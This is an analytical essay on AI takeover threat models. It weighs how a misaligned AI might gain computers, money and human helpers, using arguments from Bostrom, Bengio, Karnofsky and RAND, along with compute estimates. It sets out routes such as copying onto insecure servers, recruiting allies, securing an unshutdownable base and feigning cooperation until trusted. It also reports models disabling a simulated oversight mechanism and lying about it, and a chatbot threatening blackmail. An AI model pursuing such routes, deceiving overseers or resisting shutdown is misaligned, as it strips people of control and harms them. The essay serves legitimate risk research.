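# What a misaligned AI would need to take control: insecure computers, insecure money and people who can be influenced

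## Why an AI without a body would need computers, money and people

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. This has not happened, and researchers disagree sharply about whether it could. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on a related outcome, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report, a review of the evidence, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Loss of control is not always a takeover, because a system that nobody can switch off may still have little influence over anything. Some experts think loss of control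 could end in human extinction. Others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Arguments about takeover usually begin with a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be malicious, since training can go wrong in ordinary ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a program learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. Both failures were harmless, but they show how training that looks reasonable can produce a goal nobody chose.

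A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Running the model takes computing power, or compute, so anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, for instance to write files or use websites, with little human supervision.

Some AI systems steer robots, but most produce text and commands, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that cognitive ability does not by itself confer physical, economic or political power. They answer the objection that "AI has no body" by saying that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and people who act on what a system tells them. Anyone who argues that a takeover is possible therefore has to say which channels would let a system's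 outputs affect the world. Most such arguments assume that there are computers the system can break into, money it can steal or earn, and people it can persuade or pay. Each assumption is a resource condition, meaning a claim that something the system would need is available to it in the world as it is.

### Why resources would help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for nearly any goal. The American researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot can't play chess.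 By the same reasoning, Omohundro said in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. His only assumption about its design was that it picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The basic resources he listed were space, time, free energy and matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He gave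 the example of filing a tax return, which most adults have good reason to do without having a drive to do it.

On this view, even a modest goal can give an agent reason to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that all met the specification, then keep rechecking, with less benefit each time. It would continue only as long as using the resources had no relevant downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

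Bostrom's strongest case for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology so mature that acquiring more matter and energy takes almost no effort. He accepted that agents without such technology may often find more resources not worth the effort, and that competition between agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways nobody yet understood. Whether acquiring resources is worthwhile therefore depends on how hard it is. If computers are insecure, money is poorly guarded and people can be persuaded, then acquiring resources on Earth would already be easy for systems well short of a superintelligence.

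The argument also needs a definition of what it means for a resource to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. One possible definition is that a resource promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it. But if any increase counts, however tiny, then a spare dollar promotes almost every goal, and the thesis becomes easy to defend but nearly useless for predicting what an agent will do.

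A weak version of the claim can at least be proved. Sienicki and Sienicki state it in terms of policies. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for acting, which settles what the system does in every situation it may meet. Π₁ is the set of policies open to the system now. Π₂ is a set that contains everything in Π₁ and possibly more, which mathematicians write as Π₁ ⊆ Π₂. The letter h stands for the history so far, M for a model of how the environment responds, and U for a score that ranks every possible course of events by how well it meets the objective. V_M(π | h) is then the expected value of that score when the system follows π from h onwards in the environment M. The result is:

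sup { V_M(π | h) : π ∈ Π₂ } ≥ sup { V_M(π | h) : π ∈ Π₁ }

The abbreviation "sup" stands for supremum, which for a finite list is the largest value. If a system gains more policies to choose from and nothing else changes, the best value it can attain cannot fall, because the best policy in the smaller set is still available in the larger one. Suppose a chess program can choose between two policies that would win 40 and 60 games on average. Adding a third policy that wins 50 leaves the best at 60, while adding one that wins 75 raises the best to 75.

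We can conclude very little about real machines from this result. The extra options may add no value. The result also assumes that the environment, the objective and the history stay fixed, and that gaining new options doesn't reduce the value of the old ones. Acquiring resources rarely meets these conditions in practice, because it takes time, changes the surroundings and can provoke the owner of whatever the system has taken.

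The bigger gap is between the optimal policy and the policy a system follows. Training with rewards does not guarantee a system that maximises reward once it is in use. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. They showed that under certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to keep options open. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this theorem also concerns optimal policies and does not show that trained systems behave the same way. Whether a real system would look for extra compute or cash, and whether it would use them well, are empirical questions.

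### Bengio's account of a system that spreads

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and chairs the International AI Safety Report, has described how a system might use these resources. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He said no such system existed then.

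Bengio argued that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle reach human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, he argued, partly because software can be copied. A system on one computer could replicate itself on any number of others "to which it has access", and the copies could pool what they learned. If its goals did not strictly include human well-being, people might become its competitors or obstacles. Bengio considered the objection that harm is possible but not certain, and that engineers may yet learn to align such systems. He answered that they had not yet learned how, and that a large difference in power could magnify even a slight misalignment.

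The essay gives two ways for such a system to act. It might discover serious weaknesses in computer security, or it might use its command of language to influence people's emotions and beliefs, which is how, Bengio wrote, a rogue AI "with no actual robotic body could wreak havoc". A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) added money. He argued that a system could be catastrophically dangerous even if it didn't surpass people at everything and needed them to do anything physical, as long as it could manipulate or pay them.

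*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) describes more of a sequence. It considers a system far more capable than people and intent on its own survival. The system could scatter copies of itself across insecure computers around the world, making it hard to turn off. It would try to influence people in its favour through persuasion, threats and cyberattacks. It would have reason to try to eliminate humans only after robotic manufacturing had reduced its dependence on them.

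An AI without a body would rely on people for electricity, repairs and new chips until robots could do that work. To take control, it would depend heavily on human help, willing or not, arguably more than on copying itself.

An AI might seek to survive because an operator gave it that goal, since some people say openly that they would like AI to replace humanity. Survival might also emerge as a subgoal of some other goal. For this, Bengio relies on Omohundro's argument, which has the gaps already described. To show that other researchers share the concern, he cites a survey of nearly 3,000 people who had published machine learning papers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

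The survey measures opinion, and neither the essay nor the later paper measures the resources themselves. Bengio assumes that the world has plenty of insecure computers, which is surely true in some sense, but he does not estimate how many could run a large model or how long their owners would take to notice an intrusion. A machine with weak security but too little memory to hold the weights might be useful to an intruder for other purposes, but the AI could not run on it.

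### What each resource would do, and what it could be exchanged for

An AI would need computers first because a model cannot run without them. Extra machines would let it think faster or work on more tasks at once, and a copy in a second place would survive a shutdown in the first. Bostrom noted that preserving any particular machine may hardly matter for software that can copy itself exactly, as long as some copy with the same goals survives. Computers also hold things an intruder would value, such as data, funds and passwords to other computers.

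An AI could use money to get what it needs from other people, including computing power, which it could rent without breaking into anything. It could also pay people to work for it, and someone hired for an ordinary job need not share their employer's aims or even know who the employer is.

People can do things that software can't, such as moving objects, signing contracts and vouching for someone. They can also give a system authority that it couldn't get by hacking, and they can decline to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down and still find it hard to do, because it has come to depend on what the system provides.

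These resources can partly substitute for one another. Money buys compute and labour. A system can use compute to earn money by doing work that somebody will pay for. Supporters can donate funds or run a model on their own machines. A system could, in Bengio's phrase, "manipulate or pay" people, so it might still get their help if it were bad at persuasion or had no money. Evidence that a system can't get one resource in a particular way therefore doesn't show that it can't get what it needs by other means. If every bank account were safe from theft, a system with a marketable skill could still have an income, and if AI-written arguments persuaded nobody, it could still hire people.

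But nearly every trade of one resource for another involves someone who can ask questions, delay or refuse. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies use before renting out machines. A system with money but no acceptable identity would therefore have had trouble renting computers. The resources an AI obtains may also be of little use because they are irrelevant to its task, unreliable or monitored. Being able to substitute one resource for another makes it harder to rule out a takeover by closing off just one, but each trade also gives banks, hosting companies or employers a chance to notice.

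### Ability, tendency and surroundings

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Public arguments about takeover often fail to distinguish these three conditions.

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Their list of relevant capabilities includes an AI's ability to plan and act autonomously, deceive and persuade people, evade oversight, and make and maintain copies of itself. They judged that AI systems in late 2025 showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They expected the capabilities to keep improving.

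Propensity is what a system tends to do in use. The usual worry is misalignment, but a person could also direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it. The deployment environment is what people use a system for and the access and permissions it has. A model with an account at a cloud provider has much more opportunity to copy itself than the same model running as a customer service chatbot, which has little.

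Each factor can be present without the others, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of all three. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended it to produce such messages, so they are evidence about its propensity, but not evidence that it could have carried out the threats. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. These tests show an ability, though only in a simulated setting, and are much weaker evidence of how models behave without such an instruction.

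Whether an AI could get computers, money and people depends mainly on its surroundings, which extend beyond the deployment environment in the narrow sense of the setting where someone has chosen to put the system. The insecure computers in Bengio's account belong to strangers who never chose to deploy an AI. Developers can restrict what their own model may access, but they can't patch the world's servers or control who answers a job advertisement. Commercial pressure also affects the deployment environment itself, because a company can often get more work out of agents with broad access, and limiting that access takes time and money.

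Whether a computer is insecure depends partly on the attacker, so the supply of insecure computers is not entirely separate from an AI's capability. A server with every published repair installed is secure against an intruder who knows only published flaws, but it may be vulnerable to one who can find flaws that the software's makers missed. A more capable AI therefore has a larger supply of insecure computers, even if the computers themselves haven't changed. Something similar holds for money and people, since a safeguard that stops a clumsy thief may not stop a skilled one, and how easily people are persuaded depends on who is persuading them. Defenders reduce the supply of insecure computers when they find a flaw first and repair it, so any count of those computers has to specify both the attacker and the date.

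## Karnofsky's argument that human-level systems could win by numbers

Bengio's accounts mostly concern an AI that is more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also take control if there were enough of them and they worked together. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. He supposed that people "for some weird reason" keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considered whether those systems would succeed. His argument is therefore about what AI systems could do and how well people could stop them, and is not evidence that they would try.

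### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Karnofsky departed from an older argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI with six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these powers, lists their uses. Hacking would let the AI steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Social manipulation would win it support and help it escape human control, and economic productivity would earn it money. The AI could also improve its own intelligence, plan how to get around opposition, and invent technology for military force or surveillance.

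Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could outwit any single security team would not qualify if the world's security teams could keep it out by working together.

In the takeover he described, researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself and develops whatever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and finally carries out its plan openly. The world's computer security would hardly matter, because an AI that can out-hack everyone else combined could break into nearly every computer.

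Critics doubted that intelligence brings so much power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom also compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

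Karnofsky thought Bostrom's argument would convince many readers, but he did not want the case to depend on it. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he advised people who were sceptical of superintelligence to forget about it and suppose instead that AI never becomes more capable than the most capable humans, but that there are a great many copies of it. This makes the AI easier to believe in, but the argument then depends more on the world around the AI. An AI with human-level skills can only break into computers that a skilled human could break into, and can only persuade people whom a skilled human could persuade.

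### The argument as a list of premises

Karnofsky did not number his premises, but they can be reconstructed as follows. Brackets show where a premise depends on AI systems having access to computers, money or people.

1. A developer builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely could do.
2. Running the AI costs so much less than training it that the developer's computers can run hundreds of millions of copies.
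3. The copies share the aim of disempowering people, and they coordinate.
4. They can pursue this aim through the internet, without bodies. (Computers, money and people: something or someone at the other end has to respond.)
5. They make money and spend it on more computers, which run more copies. (Money, and sellers who will deal with them.)
6. They recruit human allies, who rent servers and hold property for them. (People who are willing, deceived or frightened.)
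7. They secure at least one base that other people cannot shut down. (Insecure computers or willing people, and usually both.)
8. From there they gather enough allies, equipment and weapons to defeat everyone else. (All three again, on a much larger scale.)

The base matters because most of the copies would start out on the developer's machines, working on whatever the developer had asked for. If people realised what was happening, they could attack or switch off a few large sites and remove most of the AI population. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thought they could get round it by having human allies own the property, or by deceiving a company about what its servers were doing.

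Karnofsky's evidence that computers are insecure is thin. He gave his "general impression" that software is full of security flaws and that finding them takes no exceptional skill. He linked to what he called "not-exactly-rigorous evidence": a list of serious breaches, a collection of quotations about cybersecurity and a cartoon. His impression may well be right, but he, like Bengio, did not estimate how many of the insecure machines could run a large model.

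Karnofsky's argument relied more on the copies earning money than on stealing it. They might trade on financial markets, sell research or do ordinary skilled work. He thought they could rent servers through allies or by posing as customers, since buyers don't have to appear in person. This assumes that banks and hosting companies won't ask questions the AI can't answer. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that identity checks at cloud companies were still an obstacle.

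Recruitment is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Karnofsky listed manipulation, deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment later, but he cited nothing on how often any of these would work. One objection is that history's most influential leaders won followers through their presence, speeches and achievements, and an AI may not be able to do the same through text or video. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person's loyalty, and governments could freeze the accounts it used. But people have often ruled through figureheads, and some users already form strong attachments to chatbots. The two sides disagree about how many people an AI could win over and how much those people would do for it, which neither had measured.

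Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately ran very few human-level AIs. He thought this might be more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would have little competition for computers. He described this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This scenario depends almost entirely on insecure computers, because the AI has to break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself before it has any money or allies.

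### How many copies could the training computers run?

The estimate uses figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as one guide to how much compute a transformative AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036, take about 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and need about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the same amount of compute would buy:

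10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

He rounded this to 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The calculation gives a total amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on the hardware. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the machines would have to be 3.65 times as fast and could run about 1.16 billion copies at once, but those copies would do only as much work in 100 days as the 317 million would do in a year.

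The estimated number of copies is proportional to the training compute and inversely proportional to the compute needed to run each copy, so a tenfold error in either input changes the estimate tenfold.

| Compute used for training (FLOP) | Compute to run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
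| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million |
| 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 307,000 |

The figure of 10¹⁵ for the compute needed to run a system is about Cotra's central estimate and ten times what Karnofsky assumed. *Counting AGIs* (2024), an essay that compares several such estimates, projects the size of the largest training run of 2026, and the last row uses that figure. On the same projection, training runs would not pass 10³⁰ FLOP until 2034. Karnofsky's method gives a smaller starting population if developers reach human-level AI sooner and with less compute than he expected.

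The method also assumes that the developer can keep using the computers. A company that rented them might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky argued that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked.

### Which inputs have moved by 2026

Companies now have far more hardware than any single training run uses. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and by the end of 2025 it was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI spent roughly half of its 2025 compute on running models for users and the rest on research and training.

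Estimates of the number of workers depend heavily on the method, as an earlier example shows. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If each worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common guess for the human brain, that is enough for only about 100,000 workers. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴, it would be enough for a little over a million.

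Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million people if its tokens were worth as much as human ones. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count covered only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it did not estimate how many employees the model could replace.

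Forecasts for the near future also predict fewer copies than Karnofsky did, but faster ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in a January 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026) that by about 2027 computing clusters could run millions of AI instances, each at superhuman speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would equal 50 million people in quantity of thought.

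Since late 2024, developers have improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which uses more compute for each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that if a new model needs 100 times as much compute to run, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies at first. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, called Karnofsky's scenario "much less plausible" if the first human-level systems were as expensive as OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on one reasoning test. A commenter replied that developers would use the costly reasoning to train later models, which could then reach the same answers cheaply. The post itself said that running costs were falling about tenfold a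 year. Expensive reasoning may therefore only delay a large population of copies.

Memory also limits how many copies can run, but Karnofsky's calculation omits it. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón (2022) tested the method on GPT-3, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 1,024 chips. The method suggests that those chips could run 125,000 copies. But each copy of the weights takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds 32, so only about 90 copies would fit. In practice the gap is smaller, because one loaded copy of the weights can serve many conversations at once. Epoch's estimate also draws partly on how much text OpenAI's models actually produce, which already reflects any memory limits on OpenAI's computers.

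For a single company in 2026, then, an estimate of millions of copies is easier to defend than one of hundreds of millions. Karnofsky could accept this, since he expected the copies to earn money and buy more hardware. But the smaller the starting population, the more his argument depends on that growth, which requires an AI to earn money and find someone to sell it computers. Ricón thought the exact number didn't matter much. He accepted the core of Karnofsky's argument and believed that a single system with enough speed, memory and planning ability could be dangerous. He suggested that it could also get more compute by breaking into data centres, which again assumes that they are insecure.

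### Physical limits

Millions of capable researchers would not necessarily produce new technology quickly. Critics note that the number of academic papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching rise in the pace of scientific or economic progress. Building things is even slower. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Much of the necessary knowledge comes only from experiments and practice, so an AI could not get it by reasoning alone.

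One reply is that AI researchers would think and communicate much faster than people, and could run fewer experiments by choosing them better. Ricón agreed that real experiments would constrain an AI, but thought it could raise money online, lease facilities under an invented identity and hire people to do the work. This would be slower than a sudden leap in technology, but might still be secret.

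Ricón's reply solves the problem of laboratories by again assuming that the AI has money and willing people. A longer project also needs more suppliers, employees and payments, any of which could expose it, and the AI would depend on human industry throughout. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that AI systems could arm themselves quickly and unnoticed, though it doesn't show that they could never arm themselves. Karnofsky's essay does little to answer it, because it describes the factories and weapons only in outline.

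### Detection and coordination

An AI that tried to take control before it was strong enough would probably lose. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against the view that AI will doom humanity, argues that people would then learn how the attempt had worked, watch AI systems more closely and regulate them more strictly, making the next attempt harder. Karnofsky expected warning signs but doubted that they would be enough. He noted that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together. Humans defending against an AI takeover could also unite quickly, since nearly everyone would lose from one.

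By 2025 Karnofsky had a stronger reply. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he suggested that an AI's best early strategy might be to "do absolutely nothing". The AI would be helpful and honest and wait while people put it in charge of more and more, so nobody would have a reason to suspect it and there would be very little to detect.

This reply changes the argument a good deal, because a patient AI doesn't need insecure computers or stolen money if people voluntarily give it access and authority. It does need to keep its hidden aim for a long time, while developers retrain it and replace it with newer models that may not share the aim. While it waits, it also isn't building the independent base that the 2022 essay described as essential. It is much harder for an AI to gather its own resources while remaining hard to detect. The same interview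 lists cyberattacks and persuasion as "overrated" AI risks, and AI-driven research and development as the main concern.

Whether an AI would act early also depends on its chances of success. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on takeover being easy. If takeover is hard, an AI has to weigh a risky attempt against what it could gain by continuing to cooperate.

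Another difficulty is that the essay largely assumes AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky noted that they could communicate in many ways, such as by email, but this does not explain why they would want to work together. Even a small difference between two systems' goals might make them rivals. When readers raised this objection, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that systems built by very similar processes might well share goals or find it easier to work with one another than with people.

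The answer is most convincing for copies of a single model, which have the same weights, and one developer's agents did join in an unsanctioned attack in July 2026. It is weaker for models from different companies. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. The objection applies to a plan that requires the world's AI systems to unite, but not to one that needs only the copies run by a single developer.

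### Rival and defending AI systems

If many companies and governments have AI, perhaps no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky called this a reasonable objection to many AI horror stories. He replied that a balance of power doesn't help people if all the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

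That reply assumes that most AI systems would be on the same side, which is the point in dispute. If most of them do what their users want, the defenders have the advantage in numbers. Karnofsky described such a world to Wiblin and Harris in 2023, saying that safe AIs would keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. In 2025 he added that several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones. By then he was working at Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder, so he had a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic justifies its work partly by arguing that careful developers can reduce the risk.

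The distribution of hardware gives the objection some support. Among the five developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, computing capacity ranged from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, which had about 28% of the five companies' total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute also lies outside the leading companies. A misaligned model running only on its developer's machines therefore could not outnumber everyone else's AI. It would have to take or buy much more compute, competing with everyone who already wants it.

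Some of the compute elsewhere runs recommendation systems or generates images, so more of it does not necessarily mean more defenders. The defending AIs would also have to be trustworthy. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw that made one company's models misaligned could also affect its competitors' models, including those assigned to monitor for misbehavior. Even so, this objection has held up better than the others, because Karnofsky's 2022 reply works only if nearly all capable AI systems turn against people together.

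Rival AIs would offer the least protection if one AI were far ahead of all the others, or if people were running very few human-level systems. The second case looks less like the present than it did in 2022. OpenAI alone now serves about a billion users, and a rogue AI looking for spare computers would be competing with an industry that is buying or renting them as fast as it can.

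## RAND's analysis of what an AI would need to cause extinction

Karnofsky considered whether AI systems could overpower everyone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines the more extreme possibility that an AI could kill every human being. A catastrophe that left some people alive, such as a collapse of society, would not count. Like Karnofsky, the researchers considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

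Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. To try to disprove this, they took three dangers that many people regard as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction with each.

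RAND's researchers concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. None of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone would eventually build an AI with everything it needed, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposed halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommended more research on AI safety and work to reduce the three dangers, which would help whether or not AI was involved.

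The team decided that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as industrial plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last requirement arises because extinction means that no one survives. An AI would have to keep operating after society had begun to collapse, when the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or gone. The infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

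### How the requirements compare with computers, money and people

Persuasion is on both lists, and the evidence on it comes from experiments with AI-written text. Control of physical systems overlaps with the assumption that computers are insecure, since computers run much of the world's machinery, but it is a more demanding condition. An AI that broke into an office server might gain computing power and passwords without being able to operate a factory.

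RAND does not list money separately. The list describes what an AI would have to be able to do, and money is one way to do it, for instance by paying people who would not be persuaded. The objective concerns what an AI is inclined to do, so none of the resources corresponds to it.

RAND's main addition is physical independence, the ability to keep running without human help. An AI with a million willing helpers would have plenty of the third resource, people, but it would not meet RAND's requirement if it depended on them to run.

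### Why a takeover would require less

Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thought it plausible that they could take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work for them.

An AI could want power without wanting anyone dead, and people could lose control over their future even if nobody died. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to regard a takeover as an ethical catastrophe, and finds this view especially plausible if people lose that control.

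Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for people might be enough. One commenter thought the chance of AI systems having even that slight concern was no more than 10 to 15%. These are guesses about the motives of systems that don't exist, and they are useful mainly for distinguishing the ways people might die.

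In the notes, the largest part of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth that kills people as a side effect. An AI could cause this without having extinction as its objective, which seems to contradict RAND's first requirement. Both can be true if the AI is already in control by then. Killing everyone would take a deliberate and sustained effort while people can still fight back, but indifference might be enough once they can't.

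### The reply to RAND

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory in June 2025, argues that RAND overestimated what an AI would need to cause extinction, because anyone who takes power by force usually has to kill only a small fraction of the population. The Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

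The example supports the distinction between extinction and control, but it makes control look too easy. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and the occupiers governed through large numbers of officials, many of them Dutch. An AI would have to find its own soldiers and administrators, or machines that could replace them.

The reply's other main criticism is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three dangers that people already know about. The analysts had to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they were. When a weak chess player sees no winning move, that is poor evidence that a grandmaster couldn't find one.

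This is a good reason not to treat RAND's three cases as a survey of everything an AI could do. Vermeer's general conclusion that extinction would be very hard goes further than three cases can support. But appealing to options nobody can list doesn't show how likely any of them is, and no study could count against such an appeal. The reply concedes that the debate depends on which scenarios people find plausible, and that calculation can do little to settle it. A commenter added that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools.

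The criticism also affects some of RAND's requirements more than others. An unforeseen method could completely change which physical systems are "key", but the need to keep running without people depends much less on the method. An AI with an unforeseen plan would still need electricity until the plan was finished, and afterwards if it was to keep running. It could avoid this requirement only by inventing machines that maintained themselves, or by acting so quickly and completely that nothing remained to be done.

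RAND has also studied less extreme outcomes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The researchers ran the exercise four times. It focused on how the government would respond and did not assume that the agents could survive without people.

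### How long AI will need people

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine and purify raw materials, make chips from them, and repair everything that broke. She wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities this would take, but she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

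She debated that forecast with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Part of the disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control software, which progress in AI could fix fairly quickly. Lee emphasizes the hardware more. Human hands are sensitive and precise, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is uneconomic. He expects that producing enough cheap, reliable robots will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds a prototype that can do what people do.

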